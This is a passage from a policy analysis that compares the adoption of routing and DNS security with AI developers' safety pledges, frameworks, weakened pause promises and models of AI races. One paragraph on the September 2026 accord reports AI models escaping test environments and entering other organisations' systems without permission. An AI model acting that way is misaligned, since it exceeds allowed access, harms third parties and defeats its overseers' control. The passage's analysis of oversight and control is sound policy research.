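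The FCC has never adopted the reporting duties, though some papers describe them as already binding. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), from August 2026, lists the proposal as a long-term action, with the next step undetermined. The last step was a public notice in September 2024. The proposal's main legal basis was the FCC's power to regulate broadband providers as common carriers, like telephone companies, but a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the FCC does not have this power.

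Nobody can tell whether the FCC's quarterly reports would have worked. Private reports had limited effect on members of MANRS, the voluntary routing security pledge, but the FCC's data would have been public, so customers and journalists could have compared companies by name.

### Ordering agencies to sign

The US government has twice ordered its own agencies to adopt these protocols. In August 2008, shortly after the researcher Dan Kaminsky revealed a practical way to forge DNS answers, the White House budget office told agencies to sign their .gov names by December 2009. By an industry count at the time, only about a fifth of the names were signed when the deadline passed. Somewhat more than half were signed by early 2012. The order took effect slowly, but it produced a far higher rate of signing than .com has reached since.

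The order of January 2025 did the same for routes. Civilian agencies had 90 days to put their addresses under a contract with a registry and 120 days to publish ROAs for them, which made the deadline 16 May 2025. They started from very little. The FCC had reported in 2024 that valid ROAs covered less than 1% of traffic from federal networks, compared with 36% from other American networks. (It dated these figures to December 2024, six months after it published them, which must be a misprint.)

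Part of the delay was legal, because federal agencies could not accept the standard terms of ARIN, the North American registry, on bankruptcy, indemnification and governing law. The National Cyber Director's office worked with ARIN on alternative terms. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the office expected that by the end of 2024 contracts would cover more than 60% of the addresses federal networks announce. According to the Internet Society's *US Government Networks Get a Security Boost* (2024), the number of federal routes that other networks could check had doubled since August 2023 but was still small.

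The Trump administration amended the order in June 2025. The amendment (Federal Register, 2025) removes the sentences explaining why routing is vulnerable but keeps the duty to sign. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* describes the changes as line edits that reduce the role of federal agencies in cybersecurity.

Gorman, in *Routing Security Update*, a presentation for ARIN, compares the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, which allows a rough test of the order:

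| Type of holder in ARIN's region | Registered for RPKI, 2025 | Registered, 2026 | Address space with ROAs, 2025 | With ROAs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 7.6% | 20.0% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Education | 14.6% | 21.8% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Commercial and other | 14.4% | 21.4% | 49.2% | 48.1% |

Registration rose by about seven percentage points among holders that had received no order and by more than twelve among government bodies. If government bodies would otherwise have followed the same trend, the order added about five points. The order had less effect on signing, where it may account for two or three points, since government coverage rose by two points while coverage in the other groups fell slightly. Many government bodies seem to have registered without then signing much of their address space.

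This comparison probably understates how well the agencies complied, because the order applied only to civilian federal agencies and ARIN's government category is broader. The Department of Defense, which held some of the largest unsigned blocks in 2025, did not have to sign. The government share was already growing before the order, so part of the increase might have happened anyway.

### What European law requires

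European duties are broader but less specific. NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity directive, requires important organisations in many sectors, including internet providers, to manage their security risks. A more detailed regulation from October 2024 applies to domain registries, DNS companies, cloud companies and several other digital services, but not to ordinary internet providers. It requires those it covers to follow best practices for DNS and routing security, but it does not name DNSSEC or RPKI, so a company has some room to argue about what best practice requires.

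The regulation can't explain Europe's lead in signing routes. According to the White House roadmap, about 70% of European routes already had valid ROAs in September 2024, compared with 39% of American routes. The regulation appeared a month later.

### China's sudden surge

ROA coverage rose much faster in China than it did after any American or European requirement. Gouda and colleagues found that ROAs covered about 3% of Chinese IPv4 address space in April 2025. By April 2026, 4% of Chinese routes had one, and by July 2026, 81% did.

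Kentik traced the increase to CNNIC, China's national registry. CNNIC's ROAs grew from 2,336 entries on 1 April 2026 to 95,535 on 20 July, with each entry authorising a network to announce a block of addresses. A single ROA for China Mobile's main network accounts for more than a fifth of the increase. Ten networks account for just over half. Nine belong to China Mobile, China Telecom or China Unicom, and the tenth belongs to the technology company Tencent. The increase raised coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%.

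It is reasonable to infer that some kind of central decision was behind this, because the three carriers are state-owned competitors that all moved within a few weeks, and CNNIC answers to China's internet regulator. But Kentik does not mention a government order, and no legal duty is documented. CNNIC might have offered to do the work and found the carriers willing.

The surge does show that an earlier pledge had led to little signing. China Telecom joined MANRS in late 2020, but in April 2026 CNNIC's ROAs contained only four entries for the company's main network. MANRS members may use older route registries instead of ROAs, so this did not necessarily break the pledge. Kentik notes that no major route leak has involved a Chinese carrier since China Telecom joined, so the company may have improved in other ways.

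### Which changes followed a duty or a payment

| Change | Duty to adopt | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed .nl names reach about 62% by 2024 | Public bodies only | Discounts for registrars |
| Signed federal .gov names pass half by 2012 | Yes | None known |
| Signed government address space in ARIN's region rises from 4.9% to 6.9% by 2026 | Civilian federal agencies | None known |
| Signed European routes reach about 70% by 2024 | No specific EU duty | None known |
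| Nearly all Tier-1 networks filter by 2024 | None known | None known |
| Signed Chinese routes rise from 4% to 81% in 2026 | None documented | None documented |

The evidence for government action is strongest for domain names. Adoption reached high rates under .nl after a payment and under .gov after an order. It has stayed near 5% under .com, which had neither on a large scale. Countries such as the Czech Republic show that a local registry and its registrars may reach a high rate in other ways, but nothing comparable has happened under .com.

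Routes are different, because signing became the norm in Europe, and filtering among Tier-1 networks, before any specific duty existed. Even in ARIN's region, the largest recent acceleration came too early for the order to have caused it. The number of organisations registering for RPKI rose from 891 in 2022 to 1,453 in 2023, but only from 1,711 in 2024 to 1,839 in 2025, the year of the order. Gorman attributes the growth to training, word of mouth and service providers that require their customers to create ROAs. Providers told the FCC that they could not impose this requirement, but at least some of them evidently can.

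One explanation for the difference is that outside pressure matters more when the adopter has little to gain, and a website owner gains less from signing a name than a network gains from signing its routes. A ROA takes little effort and gives some protection straight away, because most large networks now reject invalid routes. A website already has a certificate, and a DNSSEC mistake can take it offline.

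### Signing without checking

Government orders tend to produce signatures because officials can count them. The order of January 2025 gave civilian agencies a deadline for signing but left filtering to future contracts with their providers. The FCC admitted that no public source measures filtering comprehensively, and considered asking a senior official at each company to vouch for the company's filtering instead.

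Signing was far ahead of filtering in Indonesia in 2025, whatever the cause, and China's surge was also in signing. The new ROAs protect Chinese addresses wherever other networks filter, but they don't stop Chinese carriers from accepting false routes to foreign sites. Supporters of government orders can fairly reply that signing has to come first because filters are useless without signatures.

State control doesn't prevent mistakes either. North Korea has signed all four of its routes, but an error during the signing cut the whole country off from the internet. South Korea has far more engineers and money but has signed almost none of its routes, so a state that is able to secure its routes doesn't necessarily do it.

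Governments also set a poor example. The US government holds about 21% of the IPv4 addresses in ARIN's region but has signed a much smaller share of its addresses than private companies have. According to the Internet Society's *Today's US Executive Order is a Serious Win for Cybersecurity*, a 2017 order on botnets first helped draw official attention to routing, and a duty to sign followed about eight years later. The government has missed its own deadlines, so critics can reasonably question whether it should set deadlines for others.

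However, an instruction to an agency is a weak test of regulation. An agency that misses a deadline pays no fine and loses no customers, whereas a company might face both penalties. The American record gives good reason to doubt orders without penalties, but it is much weaker evidence about laws that a regulator enforces against private networks, because the United States has never tried one for signing or filtering.

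This view predicts that voluntary AI safety commitments will stall when they mainly protect the public, and that developers will go further if governments pay them, buy only from those that comply, or pass enforceable laws. It also predicts that developers will comply sooner with duties that are easy to check, such as publishing a report, than with duties to maintain safeguards when outsiders cannot tell whether they work.

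## What AI developers have promised on safety, and what they did

AI developers have made enough promises to allow a first test of these predictions. Since 2023 they have signed three sets of voluntary commitments to governments, and several have published their own safety policies. None of the three sets is legally binding, and most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from documents the companies chose to publish.

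### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight safety commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, describes them as a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

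Some of the commitments were fairly concrete. Companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to look at risks such as biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including safety test results, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Only staff who needed the weights would have access, and each company would run a programme to detect insider threats.

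Other commitments were so vague that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. For example, companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

The July text also had a narrow scope. Where it mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, such as GPT-4. A company that never built such a model could keep those promises by doing nothing. The White House changed this for the September signatories, whose promises covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one at the time, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

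Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their word.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and looked for evidence on each indicator for all 16 companies. They accepted only documents the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, so press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

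The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
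| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

(The paper also gives 23% for securing weights. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in one part of the paper and 100% in another. The lower figure fits the paper's statement that no company received full marks. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.)

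Two of these averages are misleading. The score for marking AI-generated content is high partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Among the eight that made them, the average was about 84%. The score for rewarding outsiders is probably too low. The White House text let companies either set up a new reward scheme or add AI to an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate requirements. Eight of the 16 companies had done at least one, so on a literal reading of the text the score would be 50%.

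All 16 companies had published what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published the results of safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every risk on the list, and only they had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. That practice has since spread. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give the Commerce Department early versions of their models to evaluate before release.

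As with signing and filtering routes, the practice that benefited the company itself spread furthest. The low score for securing weights doesn't fit this pattern. Theft hurts the developer first, so developers would be expected to guard their weights without much prompting.

### What a score of zero means

One explanation is that companies guard their weights but don't say so publicly. A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. If 12 of the 16 companies watch for insider threats but only three say so publicly, the score for that indicator is 3/16, or 19%. The score is the same if only three companies watch for insider threats and all three say so. Wang and colleagues can't tell these cases apart, and they acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof.

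Companies have better reason to keep quiet about some commitments than about others. Publishing details of how a company protects its model weights may help a thief, so the 11 zeros for that commitment are weak evidence about actual security. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own. Rewards for reporting flaws have to be public, because nobody can claim a reward without knowing that it exists. The eight companies with a zero for that commitment had probably either not kept it or left it unclear whether their scheme covered AI. Salesforce, for instance, ran a reward scheme but did not specify that it included AI systems.

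Red-teaming is a third case. Under the White House text, companies promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in their public reports. Wang and colleagues write that companies promised public evidence only under the commitment on those reports, but a company that released a model within scope without disclosing how it had tested the model still broke a promise, however thorough the tests were.

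*MIT Technology Review* wrote to the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the replies showed some progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. These were the companies' own accounts, so they are limited evidence of what the companies did.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents people from detecting child abuse material. The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything, because the researchers did not measure what the companies were doing before July 2023. Companies would surely have advertised their models' abilities without a pledge.

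### Why early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

These are almost the same comparison, because the forum's six members are all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early probably didn't raise scores much by itself, though one company is weak evidence. The forum's published guidance on safety practices may have helped its members. They also include some of the largest companies in the industry, which can afford more safety staff and documentation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better.

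A similar doubt applies to MANRS members' lead over other networks in signing their addresses. But researchers could at least use public routing data to check what MANRS members did, and no comparable data exists on what happens inside an AI company.

### The Seoul commitments and the developers' own frameworks

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already made promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

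The Seoul commitments covered risk management, accountability and transparency. Each company's central promise was to have a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards or to a halt. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published one, but not whether the company follows it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, seven of which signed the pledge in Seoul. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. By June 2026, five of the seven signatories had published a safety framework: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai had not, two years after signing. Neither had Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which did not sign. The pledge may not explain the difference between signatories and non-signatories, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before the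 summit.

The frameworks differ in quality. The institute's reviewers considered Anthropic's the most detailed, with defined capabilities, tiers of risk and an officer responsible for the policy. But thresholds across the industry are rarely numerical, so outsiders have trouble telling when a model has crossed one. It is also often unclear who can stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. The reviewers found no body at Google DeepMind that could halt a release independently of the executives, and xAI's framework names no decision-maker.

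### How four developers weakened their promises to pause

A promise to pause is the most demanding part of a framework. The developer undertakes to stop developing or releasing a model if it approaches a dangerous threshold, whatever its competitors do. The Future of Life Institute reports that four leading developers have weakened or dropped such promises:

- **Anthropic** had committed to pause unilaterally. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it will instead consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.
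- **OpenAI** updated its Preparedness Framework in a way that leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- **Google DeepMind** effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework.
- **Meta** also retreated from its pause commitments, though the reviewers give less detail about how.

The main reason the institute reports is competition, which can put the first company to pause at a disadvantage. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three made their support conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on terms that others could verify. No developer has to stop if each waits for the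 others, and nobody has defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The essay sets out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken.

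A count of broken promises would not include this kind of retreat, because an AI developer writes its own framework and can revise a threshold before a model reaches it while remaining in full compliance. A MANRS member that passes on false routes, by contrast, breaks a rule it can't change alone. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but this effect on other companies would be hard to prove, since several of them might have changed their policies anyway.

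Developers may still hold back even when their promises weaken. The institute describes models in the first half of 2026 that their developers judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all dropped their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

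The frameworks have also become fuller in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's describes in more detail how its models could cause harm. The institute notes that these updates came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so they shouldn't be credited entirely to voluntary effort.

### The grades and the people who gave them

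For the index as a whole, seven outside experts graded the nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks and press reports. It also sent out a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Reviewers graded the areas they knew best, decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and measured companies against a fixed standard instead of against one another. The institute then averaged the grades. Four of the resulting columns are these:

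| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Almost every company was weakest on "existential safety", which refers to a company's preparations for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Meta's overall grade rose compared with the previous edition, from winter 2025, while the grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell.

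The findings behind the grades include that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people to cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. A test before public release would come too late to catch a model that causes damage from inside the company.

The grades are open to question. Axios points out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. The indicators also reflect the institute's position, since companies earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Mistral told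 Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that anyone can examine an open model.

A reader who worries less about catastrophe might reasonably raise many of the grades, but would have less reason to change the order of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had the three highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, which used a different method and older evidence, and Meta scored below them in both studies. But both teams relied heavily on what companies disclose, so some of that agreement may reflect openness rather than safety. The evidence of changes to the pause promises depends least on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

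The index also can't settle the question about weights. The institute left out weight protection because companies so rarely disclose anything about it.

### Agents built on other companies' models

Most of this evidence concerns the companies that train large models, but many people encounter those models through agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as shopping online or writing software. The AI Agent Index, led by researchers at Cambridge, drew on public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers to examine 30 prominent agents.

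Only four of the 30 AI agents studied had their own system card, a formal document on the agent's behavior and risks, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The four were ChatGPT Agent and Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from Google. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no results from outside testing for 23. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework or compliance standard.

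Developers did not disclose more about the safety of riskier agents. They had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that the researchers classed as having the highest levels of autonomy. For agents that browse the web on a user's behalf, 64% of the safety information the researchers looked for was missing, compared with 43% for chat agents.

Developers may have tested more than they disclosed, as with the White House commitments. But much of the gap is probably due to the limits of what the promises cover. The 2023 commitment on public reports covers new models, and a company that builds a browsing agent on another company's model may not have signed any safety commitment. Outside China, almost all the agents depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

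This dependence might offer some protection. An agent built on a carefully tested model may be safer even if its own developer does little, just as a network can be safer when its provider filters routes. But Leon Staufer, who led the index, argues that much of the behaviour that matters for safety arises from an agent's tools, memory and planning, which a test of the underlying model doesn't cover.

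### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of commitments at the White House. Trump published the text as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls what appears to be the same pact the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

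The accord runs to two pages, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It also ensures that they don't hack into or otherwise access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
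3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The language on hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents of their own.

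In some ways the accord goes further than the promises of 2023. It covers training as well as release, and it has an outsider examine a company's controls, whereas the earlier text used outside experts mainly to attack the models. But fewer companies signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined both earlier rounds, are not among the six signatories, and no European or Chinese developer took part.

Outsiders may not learn much more than before. The auditor reports to the company's board, and Mascellino doesn't mention any duty to publish the findings or any threshold at which a company would have to stop. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publicly report what they had done, for instance six months after making a pledge.

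The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. The accord's text leaves open whether some of the measures should eventually become law.

The accord was two months old at the start of December 2026, too recent for anyone to have measured compliance. The limited effect of the Internet Society's private reports to MANRS members gives some reason for caution. A board committee has more power than the Internet Society had, since it can give orders to the company's managers, but it answers to shareholders, who may lose money if the company delays a model.

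## Whether an AI developer gains or loses by adopting a safety practice before its rivals

A network that starts filtering routes has little reason to fear that its customers will leave for a competitor that doesn't filter. An AI developer that holds a model back for three months of extra testing may well lose customers to rivals that have released theirs. Routing security mostly lacks this cost. (The closest thing to it is the position of a provider that makes its customers sign their routes, since those customers can go elsewhere.)

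The four views of slow adoption disagree about what a developer gains or loses by going first. On the free-riding view, the first developer to adopt a practice pays for safety that benefits everyone. Engineers who blame slow adoption on difficulty would expect rivals to matter little, because developers would adopt a practice once it was easy enough. The view that large companies set the pace holds only if a leading developer can go first without losing its lead. Supporters of government action expect going first to be so expensive that only a rule that applies to everyone will work.

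### Who gains from each practice

Which of them is right may depend on the practice. The entries below are inferences from how each practice works, not measurements.

| Practice | Who gains most | Value to the adopter as rivals adopt | Ground lost to rivals that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer and the public | About the same | Little, unless the release has to wait |
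| Securing model weights | The developer and the public | About the same | Little |
| Sharing information on risks | Other developers and the public | Rises if only contributors receive information | Little, unless it reveals research |
| Marking AI-made content | People who see the content | Rises | Little |
| Delaying or withholding a model | The public | Rises or stays the same | A lot |

A test that finds a flaw in a developer's own model is useful whatever rivals do, but a company that builds an agent on someone else's model may free ride on its supplier's tests. Running a test does little in itself to put a developer behind its rivals, but waiting for the result can put it further behind. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI has significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4.

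Marks on AI-made pictures resemble signatures in that each developer that adds them makes everyone else's more informative. As long as many generators leave their pictures unmarked, a viewer can't tell whether an unmarked picture is a photograph or AI-made.

How much a developer gains by sharing information depends on who receives it. If a developer publishes what it knows about a danger, its rivals benefit whether or not they publish anything themselves, so each has a reason to stay silent. A group that shares information only with contributors removes that reason, but a developer gains little by joining first.

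The benefit of pausing development depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from the most advanced model in existence, a developer that pauses alone achieves little, because a rival will soon build an equally advanced one. Pausing then becomes more valuable as other developers pause too. If each developer's models add a separate risk, a developer that pauses removes its own share of the total regardless of what the others do.

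### Adding the ground lost to rivals

The earlier formulas for signing and filtering need one more term:

gain = *a* − *c* − *r*(1 − *x*)

Here *a* is the practice's value to the developer, *c* is its cost, and *x* is the share of rivals that have adopted it. The new term, *r*, is how far a developer would fall behind its rivals if it alone adopted the practice. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of AI races, includes the same two burdens, since developers that follow safety procedures bear a cost and progress more slowly.

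Suppose *a* is 50, *c* is 30 and *r* is 100. Leaving rivals aside, the developer gains 20 from the practice, but it loses 80 if it adopts before any rival. It gains only when 100(1 − *x*) is below 20, that is, when more than 80% of rivals have adopted. With five rivals, each one that adopts improves the developer's result by 20, so the developer breaks even when four have adopted and gains only when all five have.

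One holdout can therefore block everyone. Routing was more forgiving, since other Tier-1 networks could start filtering years before Sparkle did. (A holdout matters less if it is small, so *x* should really count rivals by how much business they could take.)

The threshold, 1 − (*a* − *c*)/*r*, is sensitive to all three numbers. Three of the five rivals would be enough if customers or insurers made the practice worth 80 instead of 50, or if *r* fell to 40. If *r* were below 20, the developer would gain by adopting regardless of what its rivals did.

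The formula leaves out what a developer may gain at its rivals' expense by not adopting the practice once all five of them have. If that amount is *q*, the gain from adopting falls by *qx*. When *q* is zero, universal adoption sustains itself, as in the example of the two airlines that screen bags. When *q* is 100, the developer loses 80 by adopting, no matter what its rivals do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes the industry's position. With these figures, universal adoption lasts only if *q* is below 20.

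A coordinated start can overcome a large *r* but not a large *q*, which would give each developer a reason to drop out right after starting.

### What models of AI races assume and find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the early formal models of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

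Consider teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own. A team that gives up a little safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it wins, *n* being the number of teams. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Their formulas, with *μ* set to 1, give these chances of disaster:

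| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information about each other's progress. Information adds risk because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. They assume that safety precautions always slow development, so their result applies much better to delays than to marking AI-generated images or securing model weights.

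In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, named five factors that affect whether competing developers cooperate on safety, but did not calculate an outcome. Two are close to *r* and *q*: how much a developer loses if it cooperates and others don't, and how much it gains by not cooperating when others do. The rest are trust, large shared gains from cooperation and large shared losses without it. They acknowledged that their concern depends on a first-mover advantage, and that companies that enter a market later often do better.

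Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically modeled a race among three developers that starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the three would destroy the prospects of all, but a developer that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan took the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which an unrestrained race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

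If all three followed a common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If one developer slowed to that pace alone, the other two would cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. One developer's restraint would therefore achieve 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would. But by Gan's formula for the prize, the slow developer's chance of winning it would drop from one in three to about 1%.

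A pledge by all three developers to go slowly wouldn't last in this model either. Each developer bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and it can take the prize from the others by arriving first. It would therefore accept another month of delay only if that month reduced the hazard 33 times as much as needed to make the delay worthwhile for the whole industry. In the formula, both *r* and *q* are large.

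Gan calls the figures illustrative. They don't measure how strong competition is, because Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research and then set the strength of the incentive to win to produce that result. If the risk of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the factor of 33 falls to about 7.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company can change its speed at any moment and see the other's progress. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge.

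Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both companies raced, and that safety improves half as fast as capability could. Advancing capability only as fast as safety would reduce each company's profit growth by five percentage points a year. Both would prefer that to racing together if racing carried an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year. But a company that advances alone also takes business from its rival, so a shared preference for restraint is not enough to secure it. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when the risk is low. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, and when it is high, perpetual racing can't. Faster progress on safety and more patient companies both favour restraint.

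Restraint becomes harder to sustain if the companies can hide their progress for a while, because either can then build a lead before the other responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals is dangerous. The findings probably differ because teams that choose a safety level once can use news of a close rival only to cut corners, whereas companies that keep adjusting their speed can respond when a rival speeds up, which makes speeding up less attractive.

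In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is, unlike in some other recent models, where a big enough danger restrains them. A possible explanation is that a player who expects a rival to go ahead anyway also expects to suffer the disaster whether or not it waits, so the size of the disaster is no longer a reason to wait.

People may not behave like the players in any of these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a simulated race led volunteers to choose unsafe development over safe development. The volunteers bore the risk of their own unsafe choices, whereas the models concern a danger that everyone shares.

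### How well the record fits

The practices that have spread furthest among AI developers mostly put them at little disadvantage to rivals. The companies that signed the White House commitments scored highest on marking AI-made content, and all of them had published what their models could do. By contrast, four leading developers weakened or dropped their promises to pause, the practice for which *r* is largest.

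Technical difficulty could explain much of this, since a mark is easy to add and a pause is hard to define. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, in their policies, made their promises depend on what competitors do. A developer that found pausing too complicated would have simplified the promise. Tying it to competitors' behaviour is what one would expect if they thought they would fall behind rivals by pausing alone.

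Some evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model without waiting for rivals to restrict theirs. It also lost a Pentagon contract over limits on military use. But a developer gives up less by restricting a release than by stopping research, because it still has the model and can keep improving it.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals release

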